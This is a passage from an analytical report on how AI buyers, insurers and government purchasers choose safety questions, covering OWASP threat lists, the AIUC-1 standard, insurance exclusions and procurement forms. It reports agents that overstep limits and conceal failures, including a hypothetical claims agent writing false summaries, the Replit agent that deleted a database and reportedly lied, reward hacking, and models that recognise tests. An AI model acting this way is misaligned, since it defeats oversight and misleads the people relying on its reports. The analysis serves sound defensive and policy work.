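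Other vendors' surveys also tend to find problems that their sponsors can solve. In Darktrace's *The State of AI Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), 96% of security leaders said that defensive AI, which Darktrace sells, significantly improved their capabilities. *Global CISO Insights 2026* (2026), from Okta, which sells identity and access management software, found that fewer than half of CISOs could confidently say where their agents were and what those agents could access. Both findings may be correct, since most companies have many problems and each sponsor has good reason to study the one it knows best.

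The Forum has less to sell, but its cybersecurity centre lists Accenture, Fortinet, IBM and Palo Alto Networks among its partners, and all four sell security products or services. Accenture's head of cybersecurity used the launch of the report to urge companies towards defences "powered by advanced and agentic AI". These ties don't show that any partner influenced the six answers.

Commercial interest can also lead vendors to ask about safety problems in their surveys. AvePoint and Zenity, which sell products that oversee agents, both asked about agents that overstep their limits. This supports the weaker version of the framing claim, that buyers hear about a risk once someone has a remedy to sell. It also means that vendors have produced some of the most relevant data on misbehaving agents.

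How a question is asked can affect the answers as much as who sponsors the survey. In AvePoint's survey, 86% of organisations reported a delay when asked how long data problems had held up their agents. When the same people chose from a list of steps they had taken to address security concerns, only 29% said they had delayed a rollout, according to AvePoint's own summary. The two questions differ slightly, but hardly enough to explain the gap. Answers also depend on who is asked. In a survey reported by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, 65% of top executives but only 35% of staff said their organisations had tools or processes to respond to misuse that leads to data leaks and prompt injections.

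Survey results can also be overstated when they are reported. The Forum writes that 87% of respondents identified AI vulnerabilities as the fastest-growing cyber risk. But the survey asked whether each of seven risks had increased, decreased or stayed the same, and 87% said AI vulnerabilities had increased. AvePoint repeats the "fastest-growing" claim to support its own findings.

### Do buyers fear what they experience?

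One defence of the Forum's list is that buyers put data leaks first because leaks are what they experience, and there is good evidence for this. The organisations in BCG's survey had an average of 25 incidents in a year in which sensitive data leaked to generative AI tools. In AvePoint's survey, improper data exposure was the most common agent breach, and data security and privacy were respondents' top concern about deploying agents, even though the list of concerns included human oversight. If leaks are frequent and expensive, a CISO is right to spend money on preventing them first, whether or not a vendor recommends it.

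Experience doesn't fully explain the Forum's list, however. AvePoint also asked about breaches involving generative AI assistants, and the most common was inaccurate, untrustworthy or altered content, at 40.1%. Prompt injections that got past guardrails came next at 39.6%, then chatbots exposing data to other chatbots at 38.3%. Only 18.5% said that an assistant had leaked sensitive data. Unreliable content is therefore at least as familiar to these buyers as leaks are, but the Forum's six answers don't include it.

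The Forum's survey also took place in late summer 2025, when fewer companies had agents that could do much harm, so its respondents may have had little experience of runaway agents to report. Repeating the question after the incidents of 2026 would test more fairly whether experience drives concern, but only if the Forum added an answer for agents that cause harm without an attacker.

Experience is a poor guide to deceptive models in particular, because companies can count only the incidents they notice. Many already have tools that detect sensitive data leaving their systems. In one of these surveys, the travel insurer could report its leaks accurately and still say it had never had a problem with deception, because it didn't know about its agent's false summaries.

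## Threat lists and certificates used by private buyers

Many security teams base their questions for AI vendors on a threat list that volunteers write for the non-profit OWASP. Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI* calls OWASP's Top 10 lists a "common baseline" in security programmes.

The first of these lists, for web applications, dates from 2003. Early versions of PCI DSS, the payment-card standard, required businesses to follow guidelines such as OWASP's when they wrote web applications, so advice from volunteers became a condition of accepting cards.

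### How OWASP chooses ten risks

In 2023 OWASP published a Top 10 list of threats to applications built on large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots. According to OWASP, nearly 500 experts joined and over 125 contributed actively. They spent a month proposing threats, wrote up 43 of them, and voted in several rounds until ten remained.

Contributors to the list came from security vendors, AI developers, cloud providers, hardware companies and universities. Steve Wilson, who founded the list, is chief AI and product officer at Exabeam, a security vendor. OWASP (2024) announced a sponsorship programme along with the 2025 edition, and OWASP (2026) named four new sponsors, all vendors: F5, WitnessAI, Evoke Security and Mondoo.

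The sponsors' money probably matters less than who votes. People who work on attacks every day know a lot about them and are very likely to vote to list them.

The 2026 edition, published in August, allows a partial check on this because OWASP compared the vote with recorded incidents for the first time. ReversingLabs reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm from AI, and that 6,639 of them had enough detail to classify. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a vendor's summary, says the vote counted for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter.

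| 2026 rank | Risk | What it means | 2025 rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prompt injection | Planted text makes the model follow an attacker | 1 |
| 2 | Sensitive information disclosure | The application reveals confidential data | 2 |
| 3 | Excessive agency | The model has more tools, permissions or freedom than it needs | 6 |
| 4 | Supply chain | Components from other suppliers have flaws or hidden changes | 3 |
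| 5 | Data and model poisoning | Somebody corrupts the model or its training data | 4 |
| 6 | Unbounded consumption | Heavy use runs up costs or stops the service | 10 |
| 7 | Misinformation | False but credible output leads to a bad decision or action | 9 |
| 8 | Hidden context exposure | Users can extract instructions they were not meant to see | 7 |
| 9 | Vector and embedding weaknesses | The stores that a model searches for documents have flaws | 8 |
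| 10 | Improper output handling | Other software trusts the model's output without checking it | 5 |

Prompt injection would not have made OWASP's top ten LLM risks on incidents alone. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* quotes OWASP's explanation that companies work hard to stop prompt injection, so fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the same argument would explain away a low count for any risk that companies spend money on, which makes it hard to use incident data as evidence against a popular worry.

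A plain weighted average of the two rankings would have placed prompt injection lower. It came first in the vote and eleventh at best on incidents, so its best possible score would be 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 11 = 3.5. If sensitive information disclosure came second on both measures, it would have scored 2 and taken first place. OWASP must have weighted something other than ranks, or made an exception.

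Misinformation, by contrast, ranked near the bottom among voters but near the top by incidents, and it rose only two places. It is the entry closest to deception, since it covers credible falsehoods without requiring an attacker. It would include the false weekly summaries from the travel insurer's claims agent. OWASP's remedies include basing output on authoritative sources and verifying claims before acting on them.

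The voters, many of whom work for security companies, seem to have underrated a safety problem. That fits the framing claim, although OWASP then published the discrepancy and raised the entry's rank.

### From the list to the questionnaire

A buyer who reads a list of threats still doesn't know what to ask for. Chang and colleagues complain that OWASP's lists are narrow, barely cover harmful content and are hard to turn into specific controls. Other documents connect the lists to controls. An appendix to the 2026 edition of OWASP's list matches its ten risks to nine frameworks, including the Cloud Security Alliance's AI Controls Matrix. OWASP's *Resources Library* also has a crosswalk from 51 vulnerabilities, drawn from four lists, to frameworks for security, governance and compliance.

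A consultant writing a procurement checklist for the travel insurer can look up prompt injection in OWASP's list of ten risks, find the matching control and rephrase it as a question, such as "Do you filter untrusted text before it reaches the model?" The vendor answers yes and attaches a page that maps its product to the same list. This saves both of them time, but neither has to decide whether those ten risks are the right ones for an agent that pays claims.

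Vendors also supply some of the checklists. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Agentic Top 10 Survival Guide* turns OWASP's list for AI agents into a "practical defense scorecard" for security leaders. The company also says it contributed to the 2026 LLM list. Its engineers may be right about the risks, but the company can help write a list, sell products against the risks on it, and give CISOs the scorecard they use to judge those products.

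Analysts' lists overlap with OWASP's too. Prompt injection comes first on both Care's list of 20 capabilities and OWASP's list, though this doesn't show that Care borrowed it from OWASP.

### Rogue agents

OWASP published a separate Top 10 for agentic applications on 9 December 2025. Unlike the LLM list, which treats a model as a component of an application, the new list treats it as something that acts. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) reports that hundreds of people contributed. The review board included staff from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft and Amazon, as well as Zenity's chief technology officer.

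Most of the ten entries begin with an attacker who plants instructions, steals an agent's credentials, poisons its memory or forges messages between agents. The tenth entry, rogue agents, instead describes how the agents themselves behave. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) reproduces this definition from a release candidate of the list: "Compromised or malicious agents deviate from intended goals, collude, self-replicate, or hijack workflows". It adds that such agents act as insider threats.

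Read strictly, this wording excludes the travel insurer's agent. Nobody has compromised it, and "malicious" is an odd word for an agent that omits failed payments because its training rewarded good summaries. Other accounts of the entry are much broader. The launch post by Sotiropoulos and his colleagues associates rogue agents with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI10*, a vendor's summary, includes "goal drift and scheming" among the common patterns and describes agents that appear compliant while pursuing hidden objectives. It also includes reward hacking, in which an agent scores well without doing what its designers wanted. One of its scenarios is an agent that deletes backups to cut costs.

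OWASP's main example also involves concealment. In July 2025 a Replit coding agent deleted a customer's live database despite repeated instructions to change nothing. Sotiropoulos's slides quote Replit's chief executive as saying the agent then "hid it and lied about it", but press reports at the time attributed the accusation to the customer, Jason Lemkin.

Sotiropoulos plays down this example in his next slide. He puts "deceptive" in quotation marks and tells the audience that this is not a Terminator film. He also cites an OpenAI paper on why models make things up, and summarises the cause as too much emphasis on supplying an answer. That may well explain some cases, but an agent that hides failures is still a problem for the travel insurer, even if it learned to do so in order to score well.

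OWASP's entry has seven guidelines for prevention. *Preventing Rogue AI Agents*, Velida's account of applying them as a software developer, quotes the first four in the table below. The last two come from *Rogue agents*, a lesson on the same risk by the vendor Snyk.

| Remedy | Effect on an agent that hides failed payments |
|---|---|
| Keep complete, signed logs that nobody can alter | Preserves the evidence, if somebody compares it with the summaries |
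| Confine agents to zones with minimal permissions | Limits the money at stake but leaves the summaries false |
| Use watchdog agents to check other agents' behaviour and output | Could catch the lie, if the watchdog can see the payment records |
| Prepare kill switches and ways to revoke credentials | Stops the agent after somebody suspects it |
| Check regularly that the agent still acts within its declared purpose | May miss a model that recognises the check |
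| Require new checks and human approval before a suspended agent returns | Makes it harder for the same agent to resume unnoticed |

These are mostly ways of containing an agent that has already gone wrong, which suits buyers who can't retrain a model. They also look adequate for most of the deception caught so far. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a catalogue from a non-profit that studies dangerous AI capabilities, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and concealed something. In five cases, the agent took active steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so METR thinks routine monitoring could have caught them all, but the catalogue can't include deceptions that nobody noticed.

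The entry gives weaker guidance on recognising a lie that leaves no separate record. Sotiropoulos recommends regular red teaming (simulated attacks and misuse) for rogue behaviour, but a model that recognises the test could pass it.

### How the entry shrinks in use

Vendors have interpreted the entry as a problem their products can already address. Microsoft, whose staff reviewed the list, says agents in its Copilot Studio can't rewrite their own logic unless somebody republishes them. That restriction would do nothing about an agent whose logic was faulty from the start. Microsoft also says its threat protection detects "compromised agents", which, as worded, concerns attackers.

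*Distributing Security Controls Through Harness Engineering* (2026) matches security controls for coding agents to OWASP's list. For rogue agents, it lists the relevant controls as "None" and the risk as out of scope, on the grounds that a rogue agent has to operate undetected for a long time across an environment and that this does not apply to a coding agent on a single system. But OWASP's own example of a rogue agent is a coding agent.

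Snyk's lesson describes the problem better. It points out that security tools usually check whether an agent may do something, but not whether it is still doing the job it was given. But the rogue agent in its main scenario starts to drift after it reads a poisoned document, so a reader could conclude that a good enough filter would have prevented everything.

Buyers can't easily justify asking only about attackers, because failures without one account for a large share of the publicly known harm from agents. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public reports of agent failures and flaws, 92 of which were safety failures with no adversary. Of those 92, 87 caused real harm, which is 47% of the registry's 184 cases of real harm. By comparison, all 1,054 cases in InjecAgent, a well-known test of agents' security, require an attacker. (The registry's web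 page is on the site of Enkrypt AI, a vendor.) Kumar and colleagues warn that the registry covers only disclosed cases and can't show how often agents fail. Safety failures also don't usually involve deception.

A harder problem can therefore enter a commercial list. OWASP's volunteers added this one about five months after the Replit incident, which suggests that they were responding to events rather than waiting for a product. Vendors did much of the work of interpreting the list for buyers, so buyers received a narrower version than OWASP wrote.

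### AIUC-1, a standard with insurance attached

Sotiropoulos also plans to map the agentic list to AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). The San Francisco start-up launched in July 2025 with the idea that companies would trust agents more if an outsider tested them and an insurer covered the remaining risk. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani had been chief operating officer at METR, so the company presumably knew about deceptive models when it drafted the standard.

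AIUC-1 has six domains.

| Domain | Examples of what it covers |
|---|---|
| Data and privacy | Leaks of personal data, mixing of different customers' data |
| Security | Jailbreaks, prompt injections, unauthorised access |
| Safety | Harmful or off-topic output |
| Reliability | Invented facts, unsafe use of tools |
| Accountability | Logs, plans for failures, named people responsible |
| Society | Use of the agent for cyberattacks or catastrophic harm |

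To get a certificate, a company has an auditor examine its policies and technical safeguards, and outside testers put the agent through simulated attacks and difficult conversations. The testers check whether the agent can be manipulated, gives harmful answers, invents facts or makes tool calls it shouldn't. The certificate lasts a year, with new tests at least every quarter. ElevenLabs, which sells AI voice agents, announced in February 2026 that it had obtained insurance for them based on an AIUC-1 certificate, after more than 5,000 simulations.

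The standard is considerably more than a checklist, and it covers harm that occurs without an attacker. A test for invented facts might also catch some lies, but the standard as launched had no separate test for an agent that conceals its own failures. For example, a tester who asks the travel insurer's agent about refund rules would have no reason to read its weekly summaries.

The company that makes the agent pays for the audit and the tests, plus a premium if it wants insurance, and its customers see the certificate for free. Relying on payment from the company being certified was also a weakness of TRUSTe's seals. Here, though, an insurer may lose money when a certified agent fails, which gives it a reason to want strict tests. A firm that earns a commission on each policy but doesn't bear the losses would gain from issuing more certificates, at least until bad claims drove the insurers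 away.

### A loss with a history and a loss without one

An insurer sets a premium by estimating how often a loss will happen and how much it will cost, then adding an amount for expenses, profit and uncertainty. Suppose an insurer has spent a year covering 2,000 companies that use AI agents. Forty claimed for data leaks, at an average cost of $500,000, and none claimed because an agent had deceived them.

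For data leaks, the claim rate is 2% and the expected cost is $10,000 per company. Forty claims are enough for a rough estimate, so the true rate is probably between 1.4% and 2.7%, and the expected cost between about $7,000 and $14,000. If companies with a certificate turn out to have half as many leaks, the underwriter can give them a discount of around $5,000, which is a good reason to buy a guardrail that costs less than that.

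The underwriter has seen no deception claims among 2,000 companies. If the true claim rate were 0.15%, there would still be about a 5% chance of that result, so the rate could plausibly be that high. At the same cost of $500,000 per claim, the expected cost is at most $750 per company, which makes deception look cheap to insure.

The figure is misleading because companies claim only for losses they notice. If they notice one deception in twenty, up to 3% of companies could be affected, and the expected harm could reach $15,000 per company, more than the expected harm from data leaks. The underwriter would pay for only a twentieth of that harm. The underwriter may also have a short-term reason not to require better monitoring, since monitoring would turn unnoticed losses into claims.

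The losses might also all be discovered at once. Suppose 600 of the 2,000 companies use the same model, and a new tool for checking logs reveals that it has been hiding failed payments at every one of them. At $500,000 each, the claims would total $300 million, equal to the claims from fifteen years of data leaks. Data leaks at different companies are more independent of each other, although a flaw in a shared product can cause many at once.

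METR's 25 cases show that agents do conceal things, but an underwriter can't calculate a premium from them, because nobody knows how many agents were in use or what most of the deceptions cost. The underwriter could instead set a premium by judgement, cap the amount it will pay, or exclude deception from the policy. No claims data would support a discount for certified companies, so insurance would encourage protection against deceptive models less than protection against leaks.

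An underwriter that wanted better data could require customers to compare their agents' reports with the logs and share the number of discrepancies. Insurers have sometimes produced information this way, and they would be more interested in doing so if they expected to stay in the business for long.

### Insurers' exclusions

Many companies have assumed that their existing insurance policies cover harm from AI because the policies did not mention it. Insurers have begun to clarify this with explicit exclusions. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. W. R. Berkley drafted a broader exclusion for several kinds of liability policy, which applies to claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI.

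The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI. AIG said it had no plans at the time to use its exclusions. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon said that insurers could absorb a loss of several hundred million dollars at one company, but not thousands of losses caused at once by one AI developer's mistake.

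Other firms have been offering cover for the excluded AI risks. Munich Re, a large reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018, and Armilla, a start-up, began to offer cover for AI errors through the Lloyd's of London market in 2025. An exclusion in one policy creates demand for another, and the seller of the second policy can ask for tests before providing cover. Exclusions could therefore do more than any threat list to make certificates such as AIUC-1 a condition of doing business.

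But the exclusions also show how much insurers still don't know. Verisk's clauses are based on the technology involved, so they don't distinguish a leaked customer record from a deceptive agent. Buyers can tell from them that insurers are worried, but not about which risk.

### Does the buyer ask for a process or a result?

Two other documents that private buyers use cover mainly process. The Cloud Security Alliance's AI questionnaire for vendors, the AI-CAIQ, is based on the Alliance's AI Controls Matrix, which has 243 control objectives in 18 domains and so is much broader than a list of ten threats. For each control, a vendor says whether it has the control, who is responsible for it and how it works. The vendor can answer every question correctly without reporting how often its agent failed a test. Companies can publish their own answers, and the Alliance also has a higher level of assurance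 that involves outside certification.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, also concerns process. It sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and reviews that govern how an organisation develops or uses AI. The organisation must assess its risks, consider the effects on people, choose controls, audit itself and correct what it finds. An outside certifier checks that it does these things. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate for an agent or require a particular test score.

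A company could include deceptive models in its risk assessment under ISO/IEC 42001 and require regular checks of reports against logs. Another could overlook deceptive models, follow a sensible process for all its other risks, and get the same certificate. A buyer can learn more from the statement of applicability, where a company lists the controls it has chosen and explains what it left out.

AIUC-1 combines the two approaches. It calls for policies and plans, but its tests also produce results, such as how many simulated attacks succeeded. Results are easier to compare than policies and plans, but they go out of date faster. A score from March may not hold after the developer updates the model in April, while a good process might still catch a problem that appears after the update. The travel insurer would do best to ask for both.

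### Is a short list better than none?

Defenders of these lists usually argue that most buyers would otherwise do very little. BCG's survey supports this, since the median company surveyed had only one AI security control. A CISO with one control and a week to spend on the subject would get more from OWASP's ten risks than from a research paper on scheming. The chief executive of Evoke Security, one of the sponsors, recalls that OWASP's work was one of the few resources available when he began looking into securing agents.

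Velida's experience is better evidence because no customer had asked him to secure his hobby project, an agent that answers questions about his own health data. He went through OWASP's guidelines and reported where his design fell short: the logs were not tamper-proof, nothing raised an alert automatically, and he had to operate the kill switch by hand. He also listed signs of rogue behaviour to watch for, including an answer that doesn't match what the agent's tools returned, which is what the travel insurer needs to check for.

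He doesn't seem to have automated it, however. The alert he recommends flags an agent that makes more than five tool calls in one turn, which is much easier to detect, but it would miss an agent that made two calls and lied about both.

A short list does more harm where buyers would have looked further without it. A bank with its own AI testing team might cut its testing back to the ten headings if regulators and customers accept those as enough. Such banks are probably rare, and companies with one control or none are common, so the lists most likely improve practice overall. The travel insurer could keep using the list and add its own question about how often the agent's reports disagreed with its logs last quarter.

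## Questionnaires and contract terms in government purchasing

Private buyers of AI mostly take their questions from lists that other people wrote, but many American cities and counties use a form that public agencies wrote themselves. The form comes from the GovAI Coalition, which the city of San José founded in November 2023 to help public agencies manage AI. The coalition had over 850 member agencies by August 2025. *Disclosure or Marketing* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines what vendors write on the form and what agencies learn from it.

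### A form that mostly concerns safety

The GovAI Coalition's *FactSheet for AI Systems* has 23 open-ended questions. Vendors describe what the system does, what data they used to train and test it, how well it performs, what errors it can make and how often the model changes. A second part covers monitoring, bias, accessibility for people with disabilities, and whether anyone has studied the system's accuracy or fairness. Vendors type answers of any length into blank boxes.

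Unlike OWASP's lists, the form is mostly about safety. Hallucinations come up twice and bias repeatedly, but no question mentions prompt injection or any other attack. Security appears mainly in a question about data protection frameworks and certificates. Buyers who wrote their own questions did not simply copy what vendors were selling, which counts against a strong version of the framing claim. But they left out deceptive models too, so vendors are probably not the only reason buyers overlook them.

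### What vendors wrote

Kuehnert and colleagues collected 39 completed forms. They scored the answers on a scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, a non-profit, where 1 means little or no relevant information and 3 means substantive disclosure. Two researchers scored each form separately and settled disagreements by discussion. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies, for about 20 hours in total.

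Vendors were best at explaining what their products were for, and 16 of the 39 forms got the top score on that subject. On training data, 22 forms got the lowest score, 10 the middle one and 7 the highest. Twenty-one forms gave no performance results, although 18 of them mentioned a measure, such as accuracy, without giving a number. None of the vendors that reported results had used a publicly available data set, so an agency could not easily compare two products.

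One vendor answered the question about performance with "90% response accuracy based on internal testing", which is more than most vendors gave. But the agency doesn't know what questions the vendor asked the system, who judged the answers or what the wrong ones were like. If residents ask a city's chatbot 1,000 questions a week, 90% accuracy means about 100 wrong answers. A wrong answer about the deadline for appealing an eviction can do far more harm than one about the library's opening hours.

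Another vendor wrote that it manages bias "by a mandatory human review process". That could describe a reviewer who approves 400 decisions an hour or one who spends ten minutes on each, so an agency would need to ask who the reviewers are, what they see and how often they overrule the system.

The interviews help explain these answers. An early version of the form, the GovAI Coalition's *AI FactSheet for Third Party Systems*, included a notice that vendors' answers might become public, and the coalition keeps a searchable registry of completed forms. Vendors therefore saw the form partly as an advertisement, and one wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on it. They also expected competitors to read it, and one vendor said of its own methods, "that's our edge". The coalition mainly checks that forms are complete, so a vendor loses little by being vague.

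Agencies also wanted different things. One official was always thinking about training data, because of the risks to women and people of colour. Another said, "I don't care about the programming", and wanted to know how the product solved the problem. Several people at both agencies and vendors valued the form mainly as a way to start a conversation. One agency told a vendor to answer as best it could, then followed up on the imperfect answer. An agency that does this may learn much more than the form shows.

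The vendors in the study had chosen to take part in a transparency programme, so others may well disclose less. Kuehnert and colleagues worked with the coalition's leaders and volunteered in its meetings, which could have biased them in favour of the form, but their results are unfavourable to it. They also warn that the scale was not designed for this form and that low scores may reflect the limits of public, voluntary disclosure. The study measures only what vendors disclosed, so a vendor with excellent tests could have scored badly by keeping them private.

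### Questions that could expose a change in behaviour

The form has no question about whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test. But vendors have to state the conditions under which they tested the system and how users can monitor its performance once it is in use, so an agency could compare the two answers.

Suppose a city uses an AI agent to check building permit applications for missing documents. The vendor reports that the agent was right in 96% of 500 test cases. City staff recheck a random 200 real applications and find that it was right in 88%. A gap that large is very unlikely to be chance, but real applications may be messier than the test cases. To find out, the city could run the same 200 applications through the vendor's test setup. If the agent now gets 96% right, the gap comes from the setting rather than the applications. The cause might still be innocent,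 such as a database that the agent can reach in the test but not at city hall, but the city could ask the vendor to explain a specific difference.

Other questions could help with an agent that hides its failures, as the travel insurer's does. Vendors have to explain how an agency can flag poor performance, and the form suggests ways to "retroactively review past system actions". If a vendor offers a complete log, staff can compare it with the agent's reports. The question about independent studies covers methods as well as results, so an agency could see whether any of them tested for deception. The answer about updates would help the agency judge whether the results were still current.

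Even an honest vendor's answers could be wrong, however, if the model had recognised the vendor's tests.

### What a vendor can show about another company's model

Many of the vendors build their products on another company's model. "Everyone is using GPT," one person in the study said. These vendors often can't answer questions about training data because the model's developer hasn't told them.

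Such a vendor could still name the exact model version and pass on the developer's system card, a published report on the model's abilities and risks. System cards for leading models now usually include tests for deception. The results are a useful start, but the instructions and tools the vendor has added can change how the model behaves, so the vendor would also need to test the finished product.

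The vendor's best evidence would come from its logs, because it can check these without access to the model's internals. The vendor might report that it had compared 10,000 of its agent's summaries with records of what the agent did, and that 14 did not match. An agency could then ask to see those 14. The agency would learn far more from this than from a promise of responsible design, though the check would not catch every lie.

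Some people in the study suggested letting vendors pick common models from a list on the form. This would save vendors time and let the coalition collect each developer's test results once, so that hundreds of agencies wouldn't have to look for them separately.

### Buyers as regulators

The broader argument for asking vendors such questions is that buyers can make AI safer by refusing to pay for products they don't trust. Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) make this argument in *AI Governance through Markets* for procurement, insurance, auditing and investors' checks on companies. They argue that businesses already treat AI's risks as financial risks, that uncertainty about these risks slows adoption, and that standard disclosures would let buyers reward safer products. Vendors that ignored their buyers would then lose money, so the market would do some of its own enforcement. They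 don't think markets alone can protect society.

They express a buyer's view of risk with a formula:

value = *E* − *λσ*

Here *E* is the average return the buyer expects, *σ* measures how widely the return could vary, and *λ* is how much the buyer dislikes that uncertainty. Suppose a city expects chatbot A to save it $100,000 a year, with a *σ* of $50,000, and chatbot B to save $90,000, with a *σ* of $10,000. A city with a *λ* of 0.1 values A at $95,000 and B at $89,000, so it buys A. A more cautious city with a *λ* of 0.5 values A at $75,000 and B at $85,000, so it buys B. If enough buyers are cautious, vendors can profit by making their products more predictable.

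Moreira Tomei and colleagues give examples from other industries. When insurers raised premiums for commercial buildings in places prone to natural disasters, owners installed new roofs and made other improvements to get better rates. Cyber insurers have charged less to companies with better defences, or refused to cover those with poor ones.

One case study for procurement is NASA's Apollo programme. In the early 1960s, Apollo's guidance computer took a large share of the integrated circuits American companies produced. Manufacturers had a strong reason to make the chips reliable because NASA was a huge customer and Apollo's engineers tested them in batches and rejected bad batches.

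Local governments are in a weaker position than insurers on both counts. Together, 850 agencies could have considerable buying power, but each decides for itself what to buy. They have got vendors to complete a form, which is an achievement, but they haven't got most of them to put numbers on it. An insurer can also inspect a roof, whereas a city that reads "high accuracy" on a form can't estimate *σ*, so even a very cautious city can't tell which chatbot is worth buying. The form has only slightly reduced this market-for-lemons problem.

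The formula also leaves out harm to other people unless the buyer chooses to count it. If a chatbot gives a tenant the wrong deadline, the tenant may lose their home while the city's savings stay the same. Moreira Tomei and colleagues acknowledge that expected returns don't automatically include such harm. A public agency has more reason than most companies to count it, since it answers to the people affected.

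However, the study doesn't refute the case for procurement. Most of the vendors interviewed supported more rigorous evaluation, often because it would set them apart from weaker competitors. One had found that sharing more with state and local governments brought better opportunities. The form is also a mild use of buying power because a poor answer carries no fixed penalty, whereas contracts can be stricter. The Carnegie Endowment (2024) reports that the GovAI Coalition released standard contract clauses along with the form. In an early presentation, the coalition said such clauses should give agencies "more teeth".

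### What the federal government requires

The US federal government is a much larger customer than any city, and it has used its contracts to demand particular qualities in AI models. In April 2025 the White House (2025) issued two memos on how agencies should use and buy AI. That July, President Trump signed an order called "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government". *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025), a memo from the White House budget office, gave agencies instructions for carrying it out.

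The memo sets out two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, and requires vendors that want federal contracts to measure and disclose political bias in their models, according to the Washington Examiner's *OMB directs AI vendors seeking government contracts*. Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* gives 11 March 2026 as the deadline for agencies to revise their purchasing policies. Digital Policy Alert's *Memorandum on increasing public trust in artificial intelligence through unbiased AI principles* lists the memo as in force until December 2027. Hickok (2026) criticises it for weak scrutiny of existing contracts and for letting vendors evaluate themselves, which was also the main weakness of the local form.

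The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many other agencies use, has since gone further with a clause for buying large language models, which took effect on 19 October 2026. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reports that vendors must make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively and admit uncertainty. The government may run its own automated tests and stop using a model at any time. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a law firm's summary, says the clause also covers AI agents and overrides any conflicting terms in a vendor's own agreements.

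| Subject | Local form | GSA clause |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Vendor reports its own measures and results | Vendor makes reasonable efforts to have the model answer factually and admit uncertainty |
| Bias | Race, gender, disability and other characteristics, as well as flaws in sampling | Government may test for bias and "unsolicited ideological content" |
| Testing | Vendor describes its own tests and any independent study | Government may run automated tests, including for truthfulness and safety |
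| Changes | Vendor says how often it updates the model | Vendor reports changes that materially worsen bias, safety or truthfulness within seven days |
| Poor performance | Agency can ask more questions or decline to buy | Government may suspend use at any time |

The local form mainly covers bias as unequal treatment of residents, while federal policy since 2025 has focused mainly on political bias. Will notes that GSA dropped most of its language about "unbiased AI principles" after vendors objected, but the White House memo still applies.

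Neither document mentions deceptive models, but a duty to be truthful, combined with the buyer's own tests, comes closer to addressing them than most private checklists do. If an official asks an agent whether it filed a report and the agent falsely says yes, it has arguably answered a factual question inaccurately. The clause lets the government test for "other factors" of its choosing, so the government could add tests for deception without changing the clause.

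GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), the March draft of the clause, would have let the government run such tests at any time, on the system as set up for its own staff, without revealing the questions. These tests would be harder for a model to recognise than tests in a vendor's laboratory. Several hundred neat questions in a row might still be recognisable as a test, so testers would do better to mix them into ordinary work.

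The draft would also have required AI systems to summarise the steps they took and link to the sources they used. Links are easy to check, but an agency would need a separate log to check the summaries.

The draft also shows that a powerful buyer may want less caution from a model. It would have barred AI systems from refusing work on the basis of a vendor's discretionary policies, some of which exist to prevent harm. The final clause at least requires vendors to report changes that weaken safety guardrails.

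Vendors objected strongly to the March draft, and GSA had to make concessions despite its size as a buyer. Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026) reports that the June version let vendors withhold trade secrets from the documentation they had to provide. If GSA ends a contract for cause, the final clause caps what the vendor may owe for the cost of removing its system at 25% of the affected order. But the final clause also dropped a limit in the June version, which had allowed GSA to suspend a model only until the vendor fixed the problem.

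GSA also had to decide who should be responsible for a model that the vendor did not build. Baker Botts' *GSA's New AI Clause* gives the example of a 200-person company that sells document analysis software to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Under the March draft, the company would have had to certify that its AI provider met every requirement. Under the final clause, vendors must use their "best efforts" to vet subcontractors and must collect statements of compliance from them.

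The requirements apply to a subcontractor only if it handles government data. Nvidia had argued for this approach, saying obligations should "follow the data, not the model's authorship". The approach makes sense for privacy, but it could leave a gap in protection against deception, because a developer that releases a model for others to run may never handle the government's data, even though it knows more than anyone else about how the model was trained.

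### Better evidence for buyers

Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that the coalition not certify products based on the form alone, and that agencies combine it with independent audits, trial projects and tests of the system. But a CISO in Hubback's 2020 interviews put the cost of one detailed set of tests at hundreds of thousands of dollars, which few towns could justify for a chatbot. Macasero reports in *San Jose reshapes AI coalition into nonprofit, eyes global role* that the coalition is using a $150,000 grant to help it become an independent non-profit, and that amount might not pay for one such test. If all 850 agencies shared a $300,000 test, however, each would pay about $350. The agencies would also be paying the tester themselves, which would avoid the conflict of interest that weakened TRUSTe's seals.

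Agencies could also share what they learn from products they already use. The GovAI Coalition's early plan for its registry, described in the same presentation, let agencies report which products they had used and review them. Reviews would leave out lies that nobody had noticed, but agencies could find some of them by sharing the results of log checks. Suppose an agent misreports one case in 500. A city that checks 100 random cases has only an 18% chance of finding at least one false report. If 30 cities each check 100 random cases from the same product and pool their results, the chance is over 99%.

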